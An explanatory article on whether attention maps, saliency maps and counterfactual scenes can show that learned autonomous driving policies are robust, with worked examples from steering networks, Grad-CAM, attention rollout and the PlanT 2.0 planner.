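# Explanations for autonomous driving models: attention maps and counterfactual scenarios as evidence of robustness

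## What would an explanation of a driving decision have to show?

Automated vehicles increasingly choose their speed and path using a driving policy, a learned model (or part of one) that turns sensor data or a list of detected objects into a planned trajectory or a control command. Because nobody writes out the rules a policy follows, developers and researchers try to explain its decisions after the fact, mostly by mapping where in the scene the model attends or by changing the scene and checking whether the decision changes. They want to know whether the policy drives well for reasons that will still hold on other roads and in other weather. Much of the decisive evidence on whether these methods can show this comes from 2026 preprints, which are released before peer review.

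Suppose a car brakes at a zebra crossing while a pedestrian is on it, and the brightest patch of the attention map for that moment lies on the pedestrian. The policy may still have braked for the painted stripes, in which case it would have braked even if the crossing had been empty. The map could look the same either way, because she is standing on the stripes and a coarse patch covers both. A car that brakes for the stripes might not brake for someone who steps out between parked cars, where there is no paint.

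That patch could have come from an attention map or a saliency map. An attention map displays attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much of one input element's information goes into another element's representation. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) point out in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that these weights do not measure the input's causal effect on the output. A saliency map uses gradients, activations or perturbations to estimate how strongly each input region affects the output. Even then, Motzkus and Bernhard argue in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), the map shows where the model focuses but not what it has learned to represent there, which is the open question at the crossing.

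Researchers who study explanations distinguish plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, from faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the model's output. The map with the bright pedestrian is highly plausible, because a human driver would have looked at her too, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, calls conflating the two dangerous and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. A puzzling map at least gives people a reason to investigate further.

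### Three kinds of driving policy

The features an explanation can pick out depend on the policy's input. The oldest kind of learned driving policy maps a camera image to a steering angle. ALVINN did this in the late 1980s, and PilotNet, a deep network from 2016, became an early subject for saliency maps. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) reviews these maps at length. Newer end-to-end models often combine several cameras and output a short trajectory instead of a steering angle. Their input still consists largely of pixels, so a researcher who wants to test the effect of the stripes has to edit the image.

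Other policies plan over objects that a separate perception system has already detected. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) presents one for the driving simulator CARLA. The network receives each nearby vehicle, pedestrian or traffic cone as a box with a position, a heading and a class, along with a simple overhead map of the road. It outputs eight waypoints, a quarter of a second apart, and twenty path points, a metre apart. The controller takes its speed from the waypoints and its steering from the path. This kind of policy is by far the easiest to experiment on, because removing the pedestrian means deleting one entry from a list. But the simulator supplies a perfect list, so experiments on such a planner cannot show whether a camera would have found the pedestrian. Painted stripes can influence the planner only if the map or the list contains them.

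Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take in images and language and output a trajectory, often after writing out their reasoning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, give their general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input (images, an instruction such as "turn left", the car's own speed), F is a large vision-language model, and H converts F's internal representation into an action. In some designs F produces the action itself; in others it gives guidance, such as a written rationale, to a faster planner. *ExploreVLA* (2026) lists EMMA, ORION, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 among recent examples. A VLA at the crossing may output "braking for pedestrian" as an explanation, but that sentence, like an attention map, can be plausible without being faithful. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether language-based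 models get better driving scores through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts introduced by language.

### Why a policy might brake for paint

Engineers commonly train these policies by imitation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, they collect many pairs of an observation X and the action A that an expert took, and adjust the policy π until π(X) comes close to A across the collection. The expert may be a human driver or, as for PlanT 2.0, a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world. (The main alternative, reinforcement learning, lets the policy act, usually in a simulator, and rewards good outcomes.)

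The objective does not refer to the expert's reasons. Suppose the recordings come from a busy town centre, where there is nearly always somebody on the crossing. Stripes, pedestrians and braking then occur together, and a policy that brakes for stripes fits the data about as well as one that brakes for people. The stripes have become a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right action in the training data without being a reason for it. Stripes do justify slowing down to look, but they don't justify stopping at an empty crossing, and their absence doesn't justify driving on towards a person.

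Testing a policy on held-out recordings does little to reveal whether it relies on a misleading correlation. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that the correlation holds in those recordings too, and breaks only when the policy is driving and meets a different mix of situations. Some policies in their experiments predicted held-out expert actions well but performed badly once in control. Guo, Chen and colleagues go further in *CADET* (2026), arguing that if a correlate accompanies the true cause in every training environment, neither how strongly the policy relies on it nor how consistently it does so across environments can show that it is spurious. They instead ask whether an object could physically affect the car, given its position, speed and class, a criterion that comes from outside the data.

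One can also intervene, which means deliberately changing one part of the input or of the model's internals, while holding the rest fixed, to measure the effect on the output. A driving scene with a chosen element changed in this way is a counterfactual scene. Two changes to the crossing scene are obvious, and we can write out what four imaginary policies would do in response.

| Scene | Brakes for pedestrians | Brakes for stripes | Brakes only for both together | Brakes for either |
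|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on stripes | brakes | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| Stripes alone | drives on | brakes | drives on | brakes |
| Pedestrian alone | brakes | drives on | drives on | brakes |
| Neither | drives on | drives on | drives on | drives on |

If the recordings contain only the top and bottom rows, all four policies fit them perfectly. Removing the pedestrian exposes the policy that brakes for stripes, because it still brakes. The removal does not expose the policy that needs both together, which correctly stops braking but would still hit a pedestrian away from the stripes. The policy that brakes for either keeps braking when only one element is removed, so a hasty experimenter might conclude that neither matters.

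### Robustness, and two ways of testing

A driving policy is robust, as researchers use the term, if it keeps behaving safely when conditions vary within a stated range, including conditions that were rare in training. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) includes among these variations the weather, wear in the car's components, the behaviour of other drivers (some of whom may try to exploit an automated car) and small input changes that an attacker designs to fool the network. The stated range is normally the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. For example, a car meant for town streets in winter has to respond safely to pedestrians at zebra crossings even when snow hides the stripes, while a car meant only for motorways does not need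 to handle zebra crossings.

Developers test a policy in two settings. In open-loop testing they feed it a recording and compare its plan with what the recorded driver did. The usual yardstick is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two trajectories:

ADE = (1/n) Σ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖

For example, the recorded driver, braking for the crossing, might be 4 m further on at the first waypoint and 6 m further on at the second, while the policy's plan has 5 m and 9 m. The distances between them are 1 m and 3 m, so the ADE is 2 m. A plan that stops early, with 3 m at both waypoints, also has an ADE of 2 m, even though it halts well short of the pedestrian and the first plan overshoots towards her. Researchers also use ADE to compare two plans by the same policy, with and without some object in the scene, and there it measures the object's effect on the plan rather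 than an error. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combine it with the change in planned speed to define object relevance, which is how much the planned speed or path changes when an object is removed from the policy's input.

In closed-loop testing, the plan moves the vehicle, usually in a simulator, which changes the policy's next input. If the policy brakes late, the pedestrian is closer at the next step. Models trained only by imitation often become markedly less safe and less comfortable in these tests, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). Open-loop scores are of little use in predicting this. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, in which removing the planner's perception input barely changed the scores, because they depend largely on the car's own motion. On our recorded crossing, a policy that brakes in response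 to the paint could still achieve an ADE of zero.

### From a bright patch to a claim of robustness

Zablocki and colleagues treat explanations as a fallback for testing, because no one can list, let alone try out, every situation a car may meet. If we knew why the driving policy braked, we could infer something about how it would behave at crossings we never tested. This argument needs three inferences, each of which can fail while the others hold: from the explanation to what the policy used in this scene, from this scene to other scenes, and from the features used to safe behaviour.

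In the case we began with, the highlighted patch lies on the pedestrian but the policy brakes for the paint, so we can't infer from the map what the policy responds to. Counterfactual scenes are better evidence here because they measure a change in the decision itself. According to Zablocki and colleagues, a saliency map addresses a "where" question by marking a region, while a counterfactual explanation addresses a "what" question and is meant to identify the smallest change to the scene that would have switched the decision. This works only if the edit changes nothing else that could affect the decision. If the editing software removes the pedestrian and also smudges the stripes under her feet, we still can't tell which of the two the policy was responding to.

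Even if the policy really used the pedestrian, we still know about only one scene. The policy that needs pedestrian and stripes together shows how a conclusion from one scene can fail in others, and PlanT 2.0 is a real example. Gerstenecker and colleagues took a scene where the planner steered around roadworks in the car's lane, and moved the roadworks to the opposite lane and then to the roadside. The planner swerved as before. When they removed the cones and left only the warning sign, it did not react to the obstacle. An explanation that the roadworks caused the original swerve would have been true, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that the planner avoids obstacles in its path. This planner had the best published closed-loop scores among learned planners on one of the standard benchmarks, so a good driving record does not guarantee this either. Tests of VLAs describe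 similar variations in words. For example, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) asks a model in the middle of a left turn whether it would need to brake or steer if a person stepped off the far kerb onto the crossing, and also has it draw the trajectory.

A policy can use the right features everywhere and still behave unsafely. *Risk Management Core* (2023) gives an example that involves no learning. Its rule for a crossing relies on the markings, the sign and the pedestrian's position and intention, and requires the car to stop at the crossing. The rule is explicit, so there is no doubt about which features it uses. Yet if the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the crossing, the rule still places the stopping point at the crossing, beyond her. A learned policy could likewise brake for every pedestrian and for nothing else, but brake half a second too late on a wet road. De Haan and colleagues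 argue that a policy must rely only on the true causes of the expert's actions to be as robust as possible when conditions shift. I think this condition is necessary and worth checking, but a policy can meet it and still act poorly on those causes.

### Who needs the explanation

How much of this argument someone needs depends on their job. An engineer debugging the policy is looking for failures, and can start work with a single counterfactual scene in which the car drives on towards a pedestrian. An accident investigator needs an account of only one scene, but it has to be faithful. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. The investigator would want a record of what the vehicle observed and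 which road rules and signs it acted on.

Passengers have less time and less use for detail. User studies that Zablocki and colleagues review suggest that explanations increase passengers' trust most when they are short and come before the manoeuvre, and that too much information can make people anxious. However, a plausible attention map could raise trust whether or not it accurately reflects how the model made its decision.

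The safety assessor has the hardest task, because a claim of robustness covers the whole operational design domain. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To use explanations in one, the assessor needs evidence for all three inferences: interventions that show what information the policy used, enough varied scenes to show that the policy keeps using it, and driving tests that show the car stops in time.

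## How are attention and saliency maps of a driving model produced?

A developer can read attention weights directly from a policy that computes them, but needs a separate calculation to make a saliency map from activations or gradients. Neither kind of map is produced by changing the scene, so some early papers that published maps for networks that only steered also tested those maps by changing the image.

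### Attention weights in a steering network

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to turn video from a front camera into a steering command. The network receives each frame at 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers, which apply small learned filters across the image, reduce the frame to a grid of 10 by 20 locations. Each location i then has a feature vector xᵢ, a list of 64 numbers describing what the filters responded to in that part of the image. A further layer gives each location a score sᵢ, based on its features and on a running memory of earlier frames, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

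αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1 over the 200 locations, so one location can gain weight only if others lose it. The network multiplies each feature vector by its weight. Many attention models then add the results into a single vector, Σ αᵢxᵢ. Kim and Canny instead join the 200 weighted vectors end to end into a list of 12,800 numbers, and they report that this predicts steering significantly better. Later layers turn the list into the steering command. The attention map is a picture of the αᵢ, enlarged eightfold to the size of the image and blurred.

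A location can have a large attention weight without affecting the steering, because the later layers may not use its features. Kim and Canny expect this to happen often, because the attention layer has to let through everything that might matter. That includes trees and bushes in the parts of the image where road signs usually stand, and only the later layers separate the signs from the bushes.

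*Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes a weighted sum of feature vectors from 48 fixed, overlapping boxes in the image. A separate attention layer sets the weights for each navigation command, such as "turn left". The sum doesn't preserve where each vector came from, so the attention layer needs to receive all the boxes at once in a fixed order. When the researchers scored each box independently, the share of one-turn episodes that the car completed in the CARLA simulator fell from 97% to 47%. Across the benchmark, the full model completed 84% of episodes, against 69% for a version without attention. That version also used the whole image instead of boxes, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

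Neither of these maps could have helped with our car at the zebra crossing, because both concern steering. Cultrera and colleagues kept the throttle constant, and Kim and Canny left out frames in which the car had stopped. A region that has no effect on steering might be the only reason to brake.

### Masking the bright patches

To find out which bright patches mattered, Kim and Canny added a step that they call causal filtering. They scatter 500 points over the attention map across several consecutive frames, placing more points where the weights are high. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together into blobs and discards stray ones. The researchers draw an outline around each blob, set every pixel inside it to zero, and run the network again. If the steering prediction gets worse, the blob stays on the map, and otherwise they delete it. (The paper's introduction describes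 setting the blob's attention weights to zero instead, which would be an intervention on the model's internals rather than on the image.)

Masking is an intervention because it compares two runs of the network that differ in one chosen region of the image, whereas the raw map comes from a single run on an unaltered image. In the masking test, 62% of the blobs failed on recordings from the company Comma.ai, and 58% failed on recordings from a Hyundai research centre. By this test, a reader who took every blob in the raw maps as an influence on the network would have been wrong about more than half of them.

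Filtering changes the attention map but not the network, so it doesn't affect steering, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for it. The paper instead compares the accuracy of networks with and without the attention layer. On the Comma.ai test recordings, the mean steering error was 2.54 degrees without attention and between 2.44 and 2.56 with it. On the Hyundai recordings it was 1.27 degrees without and 1.18 to 1.25 with, and on a third set, from Udacity, 4.12 without and 4.15 to 4.19 with. Adding attention therefore had almost no adverse effect on accuracy. The ranges come from three settings of a training penalty that spreads attention over more of the image. A higher penalty made the bright areas visibly wider but hardly changed the error, so the size of a bright area depends partly on a setting the developer chose.

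The filter tests blobs one at a time, so if the left and right lane lines carry the same information, masking either one may not change the output, and the filter would delete both. The same problem arises with the policy that brakes for either the pedestrian or the stripes. Masking also replaces an object with black pixels, which look unlike the road without that object. More realistic counterfactual scenes are meant to solve this second problem.

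### Saliency maps from activations and gradients

PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, has no attention layer. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, built a map from its activations instead. Each of its five convolutional layers produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids showing how strongly each filter responds at each location. The method works as follows:

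1. Average the stack in each layer into a single grid.
2. Enlarge the grid from the last layer to the size of the grid in the layer before it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Repeat with each earlier layer until the result has the size of the input image, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

A region stays bright only if the activations are fairly strong at every level. With two layers, for example, averages of 0.5 and 0.5 multiply to 0.25, while averages of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.09. The calculation was fast enough to run on the computer in NVIDIA's test car. However, it leaves out the three fully connected layers that turn the features into a steering command, so two networks with the same convolutional layers would get identical maps even if one steered left and the other right.

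The maps highlighted lane lines, the lower parts of other cars and, on a road without markings, the cars parked along its edge. One map left out a nearly horizontal line in a pedestrian crossing. That makes sense for a network that only steers, but we can't infer from it whether a network that also brakes would ignore the line.

Bojarski and colleagues then tested the maps with an intervention on 200 images. They took all the pixels above a brightness threshold, widened these regions by 30 pixels, and shifted them sideways while the background stayed put. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the entire image, whereas shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contain most of what determines the steering. Because the regions all moved at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered. (NVIDIA later changed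 the output: in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), PilotNet produces a trajectory instead of a steering angle.)

Gradient methods do take the output into account. The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a widely used method of this kind for image classifiers, and it works for any output that has a gradient. For a driving policy, let y be the braking command and Aᵏ the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map an importance, the average gradient over its Z cells:

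aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps in proportion to their importance and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to people and has importance 0.6, and another responds to painted lines and has importance 0.1. In the cell that contains a pedestrian standing on the stripes, the activations are 1.0 and 0.5, so the cell gets 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65. A cell with only stripes, where the activations are 0 and 1.0, gets 0.1. The picture shows only these totals. If the two importances were swapped, the pedestrian's cell would still get 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a viewer might still see a warm patch on a person. Real feature maps rarely respond to just one kind of object, which makes the totals even harder to interpret.

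Setting negative values to zero keeps only the regions that increase y. This suits a classifier, where negative regions probably belong to another category. For steering, a positive value might mean right and a negative one left, so a developer needs a second map for −y to see what pushes the car to the left. The map is also coarse because it has the resolution of the last convolutional layer, 14 by 14 cells in the image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Finally, a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can differ from the effect of removing an object. If the brake command is already at its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even when a pedestrian is the only reason for braking.

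### Attention in transformer planners

Many newer policies are transformers, which represent the scene as a set of tokens, each a vector standing for an image patch, a vehicle or a piece of the route. In every layer, each token i produces a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The attention weight from token j to token i depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

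Here d is the number of components in each query and key vector. The layer adds Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ to token i's existing vector, which mixes in information from the other tokens. Carrying the existing vector forward in this way is called a skip connection. Each layer computes this sum several times in parallel, in "heads" that each have their own queries, keys and values.

*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) applies this design to a list of objects. Each nearby vehicle and each segment of the route is one token, and an extra token collects the information from which the network produces the planned waypoints. The attention weights between the extra token and the vehicles can be used to rank the vehicles without further calculation. Its successor PlanT 2.0, the planner that kept swerving for roadworks, has eight layers with eight heads each, and so produces 64 tables of weights. Lusvarghi and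 Gozalvez compare three ways of reducing them to one.

The simplest is to average the heads of the last layer and ignore the earlier layers. Another is to add up the weights over all heads and layers, as Renz and colleagues did. But by the last layer a token may contain a good deal of information from other tokens, so a weight on the "van" token is not necessarily a weight on information about the van. The third method, attention rollout, tries to trace information back to the token it started from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it for language models. It averages the heads in each layer into a matrix W, adds the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and halves the result so that every row again sums to 1:

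A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer back to the first gives the rollout.

Take three tokens (the plan, a pedestrian and a parked van) and two layers. In layer 1, every token has weights of 0.2 on the plan, 0.6 on the pedestrian and 0.2 on the van. In layer 2, the plan token has weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. After we add the identity and halve, the matrix for layer 1 is:

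| Receiving token | From plan | From pedestrian | From van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Van | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The plan's row for layer 2 becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying this row by the matrix for layer 1 gives the plan's rollout scores:

- plan: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.40
- pedestrian: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35
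- van: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25

The three methods disagree about which object comes out on top:

| Method | Pedestrian | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum over layers | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last layer gives the van more weight, the sum gives a tie, and rollout gives the pedestrian more weight, partly because the van token had already picked up information about her in layer 1. All three results come from the same network and scene, so a published attention map means little unless we know which method produced it.

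PlanT 2.0 outputs many tokens, so producing an attention map also requires choosing which tokens' scores to combine. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez add up each object's scores over the third and fourth waypoints, which set the planned speed, and over all twenty path points, which set the steering. Because 20 of the 22 terms concern the path, an object that receives attention only from the two speed tokens could get a low total even if it is the reason the car brakes.

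Rollout is better motivated than the other two methods, but it is still an approximation. It treats the skip connection and the attention as equally important in every layer, and it leaves out the content of the value vectors and the layers that process each token between attention steps. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because they made "many simplifying assumptions". In a small language model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, final-layer rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. On a sentiment task, where they compared the scores with gradients instead, the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the raw weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the network's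 internal state evolves. Rollout also does not depend on which output we want to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image classifiers, it gives the same map whichever class scores highest.

### Training attention towards chosen objects

Developers can also train a network to attend to the image regions they choose. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) did this with CIL++, a model that takes images from three forward-facing cameras and outputs steering and acceleration. A convolutional network turns the images into patches, and a four-layer transformer mixes information between them. The researchers found the original attention maps far from readable, even when the model drove perfectly.

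They prepared a mask for each training image that marks vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres, depending on the town. CARLA supplies the information for these masks automatically. Let Mⱼ be the share of the mask that falls in patch j, and Aⱼ the attention that patch j receives in the last layer, averaged over heads and receiving patches. The attention loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

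L_att = Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ/Aⱼ)

If the mask puts half its weight on a pedestrian and half on a lane line, while the model puts 0.25 of its attention on each and 0.5 on the sky, the loss is 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss is zero when the attention matches the mask. Training minimises 10 times this loss plus the usual error in steering and acceleration. The model needs no masks when driving.

The results in CARLA were as follows, where the driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

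| Training data | Measure | Without attention loss | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours, one town | Routes completed successfully | 41% | 79% |
| 14 hours, one town | Driving score | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| 55 hours, six towns | Routes completed successfully | 70% | 73% |
| 55 hours, six towns | Driving score | 36.5 | 58.2 |

The models trained on 14 hours of data drove in a new town and new weather, while those trained on 55 hours drove in new weather but in a town that the training data covered. Each figure averages three test runs with different random traffic. With 55 hours of data, the three-point gain in completed routes is smaller than the variation between runs, but the gain in driving score is well above it. The loss helped most when data were scarce, raising the success rate from 16% to 65% with four hours of recordings. With the 14-hour set, deliberately flawed masks still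 gave a success rate of 71%, which matters because masks for real roads would contain errors. Giving the model the mask as an extra input barely changed the success rate (42%).

After this training, the maps outlined the chosen kinds of object. Porres and colleagues, who judged the maps by eye, show one scene in which both versions brake correctly for a pedestrian, but only the version with the attention loss has a map a person can interpret. Since the loss rewards attention for matching the mask, a map that resembles the mask shows that the training worked. The map would look equally convincing if the later layers made little use of the highlighted patches. The mask also marks pedestrians and lane markings alike, so matching it doesn't teach the model which of them is a reason to brake. Whether trained attention is evidence of robustness is therefore a separate question from whether it improves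 driving scores.

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, changed a model's saliency maps without specifying which objects to highlight. Their loss is lower when the feature maps of a convolutional driving model respond to different parts of the image. On one set of CARLA routes, the driving score rose from 53 to 62. The highlighted regions covered 27% to 33% of the area of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights, depending on the town, compared with 6% to 9% before. But the share of the highlighted area that lay on such objects stayed at 1% to 2%. That is roughly what we would expect if the highlighted area had simply grown, so I would not take the better coverage as a sign that the maps had become more selective.

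### Which recent models still expose attention weights?

The steering networks of 2017 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, although their successors still use the same kinds of map. Among recent planners, PlanT 2.0 is the clearest example of a model with usable attention weights. Its code is open, each token stands for a whole object, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could extract the weights from a single run. Attention weights are also available in several older camera-and-lidar models, including TransFuser, InterFuser and ReasonNet, whose developers visualise them directly, according to Mirzaie and Rosenhahn. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn apply EigenCAM to their own model, which computes a saliency map from the main patterns in the image encoder's activations.

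The three ways of combining weights do not all work on every transformer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* applies rollout to a standard vision transformer but not to Swin-Tiny. Swin models compute attention within small windows and merge patches between stages, so rollout cannot directly multiply their attention matrices.

Vision-language-action models usually contain large transformers too, but their attention weights are harder to use. Developers often run these models with optimised code that never stores the full table of attention weights, so getting it requires switching to slower code. Many of these models also generate their output one token at a time, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will then favour tokens near the start of the input unless this is corrected. *AtMan* (2023) reports a different distortion in generative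 models that take in images: much of the rollout score piled up on the last two image patches, possibly for the same reason. In a driving model, a similar distortion could put a bright patch in the same corner of every image, whatever was on the road.

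## Do attention maps show which objects the policy relies on?

Attention maps only partly show which objects the policy relies on in PlanT 2.0, the planner on which researchers have tested this most directly. When one object strongly affects the plan, attention usually highlights it, but it also highlights many objects whose removal changes the plan little. The evidence on policies that drive from camera images is more limited, and most of it concerns saliency maps rather than attention maps.

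### Why a large weight can have no effect

Take a toy planner with one attention layer, whose output o is a planned speed in metres per second. Each object i has an attention weight aᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the output is the weighted mean Σ aᵢvᵢ. If we remove object i, the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. The new output is (o − aᵢvᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ), so the speed changes by

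|Δo| = aᵢ|o − vᵢ| / (1 − aᵢ)

A large weight therefore has little effect if the object's value is close to the output. With the following three objects, the planned speed is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 5 m/s.

| Object | Weight | Value (m/s) | Change in speed if removed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 0.3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Car pulling away | 0.1 | 8 | 0.33 |

The van has the largest weight, but removing it would not change the output, because the cyclist and the other car would produce 5 m/s without it. The weight correctly describes the mixing, since the van supplies 3 of the 5 m/s, but it doesn't show what would happen if the van were gone.

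*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed corrections to raw attention weights, including one that accounts for the size of the value vectors. In our example, multiplying each weight by its value gives 3, 1.2 and 0.8, so the van still ranks first. But the effect of removing an object depends on how far its value is from the others, which we can't determine from the size of the value alone.

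The formula is exact only for a single layer in which the other objects' scores and values stay the same. In a real transformer, removing the van also changes the vectors of the other tokens, and later layers then process the result. Attention is still the only way for information to pass between tokens, so an object with no weight in any layer could not influence the plan. The weights are therefore worth examining, but their sizes need not match the sizes of the effects.

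### The dispute over language models

Before anyone tested whether attention shows what a driving planner relies on, researchers debated the same question about language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a recurrent network (a BiLSTM), which mixes information about neighbouring words into each word's vector before the attention layer combines the vectors.

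"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output after deleting the word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Depending on the dataset, the average correlation was between −0.02 and 0.49 for gradients and between −0.01 and 0.47 for deletion. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. Mixing information between words before the attention layer therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement, and transformer planners also mix information between their inputs extensively.

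Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights in a trained model and left everything else unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. But in some tasks, such as detecting diabetes from hospital notes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

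Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. A trained network computes its weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, and no single network may be able to produce them all. Also, when nearly 200 words are combined into one number, many different weightings would be expected to give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete second models to match the first model's predictions while using different weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found.

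Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the alternative weights were equally good by passing them to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter, and on three of the four datasets the alternatives were much less informative.

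They also checked whether each task needs attention. On one set of news articles, a model with its attention weights fixed to be equal scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights, so they excluded that dataset from the dispute. A similar check casts doubt on the attention maps from Kim and Canny's steering network, where adding an attention layer hardly changed the steering error. (Leaving out the layer is not quite the same as making its weights equal.) If a network steers as well without attention, its attention map is unlikely to explain the steering.

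Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. A claim of robustness needs a faithful explanation, so the correlation results, which both papers accept, matter more here than the argument about replaced weights. Those results are also limited, since Jain and Wallace say gradients and deletion are not a ground truth.

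Raw attention weights may also be a poorer guide to what a model relies on than weights combined with their gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words and recorded how soon the model's decision flipped. Rankings based on the combination predicted this better than the weights alone.

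### Does the map depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that looks the same afterwards can't reflect what the model learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network was random.

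They also trained models on randomly shuffled labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of the training images. A map that looks the same for such a model and for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how images relate to labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit when the model had been trained on shuffled labels.

Looking at the pictures is a poor way to judge tests that randomise a network's layers. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, still produced a recognisable bird after the researchers had randomised many layers. But the correlation between the old and new signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. An edge detector, which needs no training, produced pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps. Pedestrians and lane lines have sharp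 edges, so a map that does little more than detect edges could look sensible on a street scene.

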